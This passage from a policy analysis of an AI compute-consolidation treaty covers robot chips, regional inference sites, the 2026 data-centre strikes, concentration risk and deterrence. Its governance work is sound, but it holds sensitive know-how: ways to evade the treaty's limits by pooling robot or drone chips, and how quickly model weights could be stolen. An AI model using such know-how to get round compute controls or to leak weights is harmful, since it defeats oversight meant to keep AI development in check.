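That is just above the MIRI draft's limit of 16, and the result is the same at the 16-bit speed the draft's definition uses. The server also has 2,100 gigabytes of memory, well over the limit of 1,280. It would count as a covered cluster and have to move to a larger declared site, although it only directs 56 robots.

The factory could instead put a Jetson Thor in each robot. A Thor has an ordinary 8-bit speed of 517 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.26 H100e, so 56 of them total 14.6 H100e. That is below the limit on speed, but together they have 7,168 gigabytes of memory.

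| Equipment in one building | Speed | Memory | Over the limit of 16 H100e or 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, for 56 robots | 18.2 H100e | 2,100 GB | Yes, on both |
| 4 B300s, for 28 robots | 9.1 H100e | 1,050 GB | No |
| 56 robots with a Thor each | 14.6 H100e | 7,168 GB | Yes, on memory |
| 11 robots with a Thor each | 2.9 H100e | 1,408 GB | Yes, on memory |
| 10 robots with a Thor each | 2.6 H100e | 1,280 GB | No |

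The draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster, so, read literally, the eleventh robot would turn an ordinary workshop into a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, since the memory limit is aimed at split training runs, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex. A Thor's main processor and AI processor also share memory, so how much of it counts could be disputed.

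But the draft's articles on definitions and consolidation contain no exemption for chips in robots. The draft lets its technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but only to the limits on how much computation developers may use for training, so these would not cover a depot full of self-driving cars with large on-board memories.

New chips will make the problem more common. Nvidia's next server, with eight Rubin chips, is equivalent to about 71 H100s, and two Rubin chips would exceed the speed limit.

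### Exemptions, regional sites and local fallback

Exempting on-board chips is the easiest solution for robot owners, but it would leave some computing power outside the declared sites. Chiam and colleagues consider a scenario in which manufacturers make a million Jetson-class chips in 2030. If each ran at a Thor's speed, together they would provide about 260,000 H100e, or a little over 1% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

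That is a small share, but a single large owner could have enough Thors to reach the draft's ceiling on training, 10^24 FLOP. A warehouse with 1,000 of them could do so in about 45 days at half speed. It would probably take longer, because a Thor reads its memory at about a twelfth of an H100's speed and robots communicate over wireless links that are much slower than the connections in a training cluster. Training methods that need less communication would reduce the second problem.

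An exemption should therefore apply to working robots rather than to a type of chip. Otherwise, a buyer could order 1,000 Thor modules, put them in racks and declare them as spare parts. The rule could cap each robot's computing speed and memory, and require owners to register spare and scrapped chips above a certain number. Manufacturers could also limit the speed of links between robot chips. This would hinder their use in servers but not in robots, which need fast connections only to their own cameras and motors.

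Regional declared sites would suit fleets that need larger models. A site that serves everything within 1,000 kilometres covers about 3 million square kilometres, so half a dozen could cover the contiguous United States and about a hundred could cover the world's inhabited land. A round trip of about 35 milliseconds is short enough for DreamZero and for all the tasks Black and colleagues tested. Inspecting a hundred sites would also be manageable, but smaller countries might have to rely on a neighbour's site, which carries political risks.

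The remaining option is to run the large model at a regional site and give the robot enough computing power to manage without it for a while.

| Rule | Effect on robots | Work for inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt on-board chips | None, if the model fits on board | Tracking robot chips and preventing owners from pooling them | Computing power outside declared sites |
| Require large models to run at regional sites | Tens of milliseconds of extra delay | About a hundred sites | Many robots stop if one site fails |
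| Remote planning with local fallback | Same delay, but safe behaviour without a link | Regional sites and some tracking of robot chips | Two control systems to build and test |

Remote planning with local fallback is the best choice for most general-purpose robots. It needs an exemption for on-board chips too, but the cap could be fairly low, because the on-board model only has to keep the robot safe and perhaps finish a simple job. Robots with small models that already fit on board could use the same exemption and would not need the regional sites. A factory that insisted on its own server could stay under the limit with four B300s, as long as its robots' chips did not count towards the total.

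### When the connection fails

A robot that depends on a remote model needs to detect quickly when the link has failed. Chiam and colleagues list three safeguards: an alarm when replies take too long, a check for a regular signal from the server, and a rule that rejects instructions based on pictures that are too old. Once any of these is triggered, a simple program on the robot has to take over.

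What that program should do depends on the robot. An arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop where it is. A walking robot would fall over if it froze, and a drone would crash, so they need enough computing power to balance or land. A home robot carrying boiling water should put it down before it stops.

Some robots can avoid bad connections. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) treats the place from which a robot sends its request as part of its route. For example, a warehouse robot might ask for its next plan before it enters an aisle with poor reception. This does not help in a mine or on a remote farm with no usable signal. Robots there need their models on board or on a small server nearby, and an agreement would have to allow for this.

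Consolidation would change the scale of failures more than their frequency. Most interruptions probably happen on the local wireless network and affect a few robots at a time, wherever the server is. A failure at a regional site, whether from a broken cable, a power cut or an attack, could stop every robot in the region at once. A second site with spare capacity could take over, and the extra delay would be much better than stopping. For a robot that normally uses a site 500 kilometres away, switching to one 2,000 kilometres away would add about 22 milliseconds on the assumptions used earlier.

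Inspectors could cause the same kind of failure by cutting the power to a site that was controlling moving machines. A regulator should therefore test whether robots stop safely when the remote model is disconnected without warning, and require them to pass. If robots cannot stop safely, officials will hesitate to cut the power in an emergency.

### Military devices

Armed forces have strong reasons to keep computing power on board their weapons. Enemies jam radio links, and although some remotely piloted weapons trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid this, the cable limits where they can go. A drone that needed a declared site to plan its route could therefore be useless in combat. Generals would count this risk as a drawback of such a rule, in addition to the 35 milliseconds of delay.

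They would be just as reluctant to let inspectors examine the chips inside their weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found that this was among the hardest problems in verifying any AI agreement. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, and an owner could install different software after the inspectors left. Harack and colleagues expect that, after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules for data centres but would still have only a limited ability to verify rules for AI weapons.

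A consolidation agreement would require inspectors to know less than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. They would need to know that a drone owner had not removed the chips from thousands of drones and built a training cluster with them, but not how the drones choose their targets. Harack and colleagues discuss a method that could help, which is to show that a device has too little computing power, memory or electricity for a prohibited use. They have full autonomy in mind, but capping these resources on each device could serve the same purpose for training.

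Even a count of chips would be sensitive, because it would reveal roughly how many drones a country had. The count would also be important, because 100,000 drones with a Thor in each would have a combined computing power of 26,000 H100e, enough on paper to perform 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. Most drones probably carry much weaker chips, but a government that wanted a hidden reserve of computing power could choose stronger ones and describe them as military equipment.

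Rival governments would probably exempt weapons from inspection because they would not sign an agreement otherwise. They could still track chips from the factory and agree on how many each country's armed forces may receive. This would reveal the size of the military stock without showing which devices contained the chips. Governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services to notice if military chips ended up in a data centre.

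## Attacks, outages and theft at concentrated sites

Consolidation would put more computing power at fewer sites, so each fire, software fault, bomb or theft could do more harm. Bombing was mostly a hypothetical risk until 2026. Since then, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all struck commercial data centres, and the results are the best evidence so far of how such sites fail and recover.

### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

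In early 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

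Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from the firefighting did further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking, payment and delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that back each other up. The UAE region had three, and customers who kept copies in more than one could survive the loss of any single zone. The drones disabled two at once, so the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

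Recovery took far longer than AWS first suggested. On March 2, the company said it would need "at least a day" to restore power and connections, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. On April 1, the database company MongoDB still listed two UAE zones as significantly impaired in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Another drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain that day. The loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

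On September 15, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Most customers had already left by then. AWS had told them in March to back up their data and move to regions such as the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific, according to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026). They could move because AWS had working machines elsewhere and copying data is much quicker than rebuilding a data centre.

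RUSI's commentary points out that this is awkward for governments that want all their computing at home. A small state that merged its clusters into one national site would be in Bahrain's position if somebody attacked that site. The state could keep copies of its data and models abroad, as Estonia does in its "data embassy" in Luxembourg, but it would then depend on the host country.

### Motives and the law

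Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military does use AWS, and reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude on it for intelligence during the war. However, American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, so the Gulf sites may have held none. According to a RUSI analysis, Iran very probably didn't know whether they held any, and may also have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

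An analysis from Georgia Tech offers a simpler explanation. Iran may have hit data centres because they were easy targets, being large and fairly fragile, with no air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles, some of which also hit airports and hotels. If this explanation is right, a data centre can be at risk even if it contributes nothing to a war.

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) considers it a serious question whether a data centre that supports military planning or targeting can lawfully be attacked, but finds too little public evidence to conclude that the Gulf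 strikes were lawful.

Cloud computing makes the test hard to apply. Lawfare notes that military and civilian data may sit on the same physical machines, separated by software. Customers' work also moves between buildings, so an attacker can't easily tell what a particular building is being used for.

Consolidation would make this worse if it moved an army's chips into the same building as a hospital's. Governments already have a reason to separate them, to keep foreign inspectors away from military secrets. A second reason is to protect civilian sites from lawful attack. An agreement could prohibit military customers at declared civilian sites.

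Attacks and threats continued after March 1. On March 11, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. On March 31, Iran threatened a dozen American technology companies by name. On July 21, its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), though nobody has independently verified this. In October, Iran's security chief warned that a new war could bring attacks on data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables (UA.News, *Iran warns of possible attacks on data centers and cables*).

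### Russia and Ukraine

In late September 2026, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine responded between October 8 and 11 by hitting three of the six Russian data centres owned by Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. Two of the three shut down completely. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, puts the combined capacity of the three at about 115 megawatts. The strikes disrupted email, taxis, food orders and payments in Russia, as well as service to an unknown share of Yandex's 64,000 cloud customers.

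Yandex restored its key services only at the end of October, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. To do so, it opened a new zone in 13 days, which normally takes months. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that 2.84% of the affected customers' data could not be recovered, but that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

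Yandex's own file storage service did better because it kept copies of each file at different sites. By November 30, users could reach 99.99% of their data again, and Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. Its taxi service also kept running, with drivers taking orders by phone and receiving addresses by text message.

LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, argues that Ukraine's strikes did more damage than Russia's because Russian computing is more centralised. By its count, Ukraine hit six large Russian data centres in October, about as many as Russia had damaged in Ukraine. The known effects fit this argument, since the largest disruption Antoniuk reports in Ukraine was the loss of fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households. But this is weak evidence, because Yandex's sites were probably much larger and Ukraine had spent more than four years adapting to bombardment.

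### Fires and software faults

Accidents can also disable a whole site. In 2021, a fire at the French company OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg took 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. Officials first said the fire took 647 government systems offline, then raised the count to 709. The fire also destroyed a storage system that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no outside backup.

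The AWS outage of October 20, 2025 began when two automated programs interfered with each other and left a blank address record for an important database service in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. No equipment was damaged, but other services that depended on the database also failed. The disruption lasted about 15 hours, and users around the world sent more than 17 million problem reports to the monitoring site Downdetector. Amazon has several availability zones in Virginia, housed in separate buildings, but this did not prevent the outage because they all relied on the same address record.

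### One site or ten

Suppose that every site has a 5% chance of being lost in any given year, and that each site's fate is independent of the others'. A country could put all its AI chips in one site or divide them equally among several. On average, it would lose 5% of its computing power a year either way. With ten sites, the chance of losing at least one is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The chance of losing all ten is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion.

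| Equal sites | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing at least one site | Chance of losing at least half the compute | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | about 1 in 16,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

A country with ten sites would lose one fairly often, but each loss would be small enough to absorb. Concentrating the same computing power at one site would mean no losses in most years, but a single loss could take out all of it.

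The figures in the last column are far too optimistic, because sites share power grids, software, suppliers and enemies. Suppose that a fifth of the risk comes from events that disable every site at once, such as a war or a faulty update. The yearly chance of losing all ten sites is then about 1%, which is 100 billion times the earlier figure. Spreading the chips over a hundred sites would hardly reduce it.

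Making the sites less alike would help more than adding sites. After the October strikes, Russian companies started looking for backup sites that didn't share a power supply or a network with their main sites, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*.

However, if an inspection agreement put the same monitoring equipment in every declared site, one flaw in that equipment might disrupt them all. Cankaya's optical splitters are fairly safe in this respect, and much safer than expiring licences, because traffic would keep flowing if the inspectors' computers crashed.

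Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which sites to hit. The five largest AI data centres hold about 12% of the world's AI compute today, so an enemy able to destroy any five sites could take out at most that much. If the world's AI compute were split equally among 20 sites, the same enemy could destroy a quarter of it, or half if there were only ten sites. The MIRI draft allows hundreds of sites and leaves the largest where they are, so it would add much less to this risk than a plan with a few enormous campuses.

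Fewer sites are also cheaper to defend. The UAE is considering interceptors and jamming equipment for its planned AI campus, and a government could afford that for ten sites but not for a thousand. Defenders would have to protect the cooling equipment as well as the server halls. This equipment makes large sites easy to find, and most of it stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that destroying some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline.

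Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, far out of range of drones launched from Iran. That distance helps protect it, but not completely. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in on trucks.

### Losing training and losing inference

Losing a training site mainly causes delay. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so one who keeps them elsewhere might lose only a few hours of work. Finding other chips is harder. The first phase of the UAE campus, a one-gigawatt cluster, costs $30 billion, and even a typical American project takes about two years from approval to running chips. A company could move its training to another site sooner, but only by displacing other work.

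For a country under export controls, the delay could be much longer. The three Yandex supercomputers at the sites that Ukraine hit run on Nvidia A100 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that Russia will have trouble replacing these chips. Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged the supercomputers. Their combined peak speed suggests they equal only about 1,100 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. A few drones could therefore seriously set back a country short of chips by destroying a number that would be a minor loss to a large American company.

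When an inference site fails, services stop at once, and so do any robots that rely on it and have no local fallback. But recovery can be much quicker than for training, because a company can run copies of the same model in other places if they have room. To cover the loss of any one site, a network of equal sites has to keep this share of its capacity free:

1 ÷ number of sites

To cover the loss of one site, two sites would each have to keep half their capacity free, three a third, and ten a tenth. Concentration therefore makes reliable services more expensive, unless operators fill the spare capacity with work they can interrupt, for which training is ideal. Under a halt there would be little training to interrupt, but inspectors might have ordered many chips switched off, and these could run approved models in an emergency.

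Russia does not have enough spare computing capacity. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that customers already occupied nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources. President Putin has since ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for designated Russian services. Owners can keep using the reserve until the government asks for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over. The same arrangement is sensible for declared sites, though a 10% reserve would not cover the loss of half of a large company's data centres.

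Training is therefore better suited to concentration than inference. A few large training sites would be easy to inspect, and an attack on one would cause an expensive delay but leave hospitals and payment systems running. Inference is safer spread over a larger number of regional sites. Since the same chips can do both, inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training a model at the regional sites.

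### Stealing a model

A model's parameters, often called its "weights", are a file. A thief who copies it gets the result of the training without paying for it, and the owner may never notice. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes when compressed, and a 10-gigabit link could carry that out of a building in 19 minutes:

1,400 × 8 ÷ 10 = 1,120 seconds

A country loses all its computing power only if every site fails, but it loses control of a model if a thief succeeds at any site that holds a copy. If each such site has a 5% chance of theft per year, the yearly risk is 5% with one copy and 40% with ten. A company that wants to protect a model should therefore keep it at as few sites as possible, although this makes its service less reliable.

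If several developers merged their data centres, each site would hold many models. One break-in could expose all of them, so attackers would try harder. But the owners could also pool their security budgets, so a merged site would probably be safer against ordinary criminals. It is less clear whether it could keep out a state that had reason to concentrate all its efforts on one building.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, make the strongest claims about current security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including staff of AI companies and former intelligence operatives, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Insiders they spoke to for an earlier report had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading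 Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did.

Harris and Harris also warn of sabotage. Many components in American data centres come from Chinese manufacturers, and some could contain hidden means of spying or disruption. In one scenario that national security experts described to them, China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs and then quietly disrupts the company's work. Harris and Harris want the United States to start building a highly secure data centre before it needs one, because adding security later takes years.

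Their evidence is hard to assess because most sources are anonymous. The public cases they list are serious, but none involves the theft of a complete frontier model. A former Google engineer took trade secrets, one Chinese group sent phishing emails to OpenAI staff, and another obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave it access to customers' cloud data.

None of these attackers had to break into a data centre. If thieves mostly get in through employees, email and stolen keys, the number of buildings matters less than the number of people and systems with access to the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND recommended that companies keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, which a company could do without moving most of its chips.

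Consolidated sites could make it easier to slow the theft of AI models by capping outgoing traffic. A connection of 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 200,000 words of text every second. If an operator capped outgoing traffic at that speed, a thief would need 13 days to send out Kimi K3's weights, even using the whole connection. The cap would have to be higher at a very busy site, and it would not stop somebody from walking out with a disk.

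### Vulnerability as a deterrent

Some people who want strict limits on AI consider the vulnerability of large sites useful. The MIRI draft relies on this vulnerability to deter violations. According to the treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It, an advantage of centralising chips is that other countries could destroy them more easily.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that any state close to dominating the world through AI would face sabotage from rivals who feared the result. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, launch physical strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

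Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty or trust between states, and it relies on methods they already have. But a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if everyone agrees on what would trigger it, and a rival cannot tell from outside what is being trained in a data centre. A government might bomb a site that was doing something harmless, or hold back until it was too late. Inspectors at declared sites would make both mistakes less likely, so consolidation strengthens the case for deterrence.

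The main objection is that attacks invite retaliation. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centres could widen a conflict. In 2026 such strikes were already part of cycles of reprisal. President Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, and Iran presented its claimed July attack as revenge for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. Neither was meant to stop a dangerous AI project. If armies routinely bomb data centres for other reasons, a government will have trouble recognising a limited strike meant only to enforce an AI agreement. Between nuclear powers, misreading such a strike could be more dangerous than the violation that prompted it.

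Governments that feel vulnerable will also try to protect their data centres. The UAE originally planned to build its five-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, it will now probably spread most of the project over several locations and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. Inspectors could still visit such sites, but other governments would find them harder to destroy. A strike also wouldn't erase a model that somebody had already copied elsewhere.

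Deterrence is therefore best kept as a last resort, after inspections and shutdowns, and limited to training sites. A threat to destroy a data centre that also serves hospitals would probably not be believed, and carrying it out would harm civilians.

### Sites near cities and secret locations

The treaty notes give two reasons for not requiring data centres to be built far from cities. A data centre that broke the rules could probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings, and many existing ones are near cities anyway. The first reason is weak, because other governments would consider force only after the host country had refused a peaceful shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites so that an attack would kill fewer people.

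New training sites lose little by being remote, and even most inference can tolerate the distance. Moving existing sites would be extremely expensive, so a rule keeping data centres away from cities makes sense only for new construction. The rule should also keep them away from military bases. The UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

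The location of that campus was not public when Iran's armed forces released a video in April with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters. A hostile state had therefore located a large site before its first phase was finished. Publishing the addresses of the biggest data centres gives states little information that they don't have or can't find, especially since Epoch AI identifies many of them from public satellite images.

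Smaller sites are much harder to find, so a published list of them would help terrorists, thieves and states with poor intelligence. Yandex did not give the location of the zone it opened after the October strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. This secrecy may protect the zone for a while.

Operators can declare a site to inspectors without announcing it to the public. Besides the address, inspectors would learn details such as which cables and cooling units the site needs to keep running. An agreement should protect those details most carefully. But foreign governments that took part in inspections would still get some information useful in an attack.

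India and Pakistan accept a similar risk. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every January since 1992. An AI agreement could offer declared sites the same protection, but only while their host country admitted inspectors. This would give governments a reason to keep the inspectors without making every data centre a permanent target.
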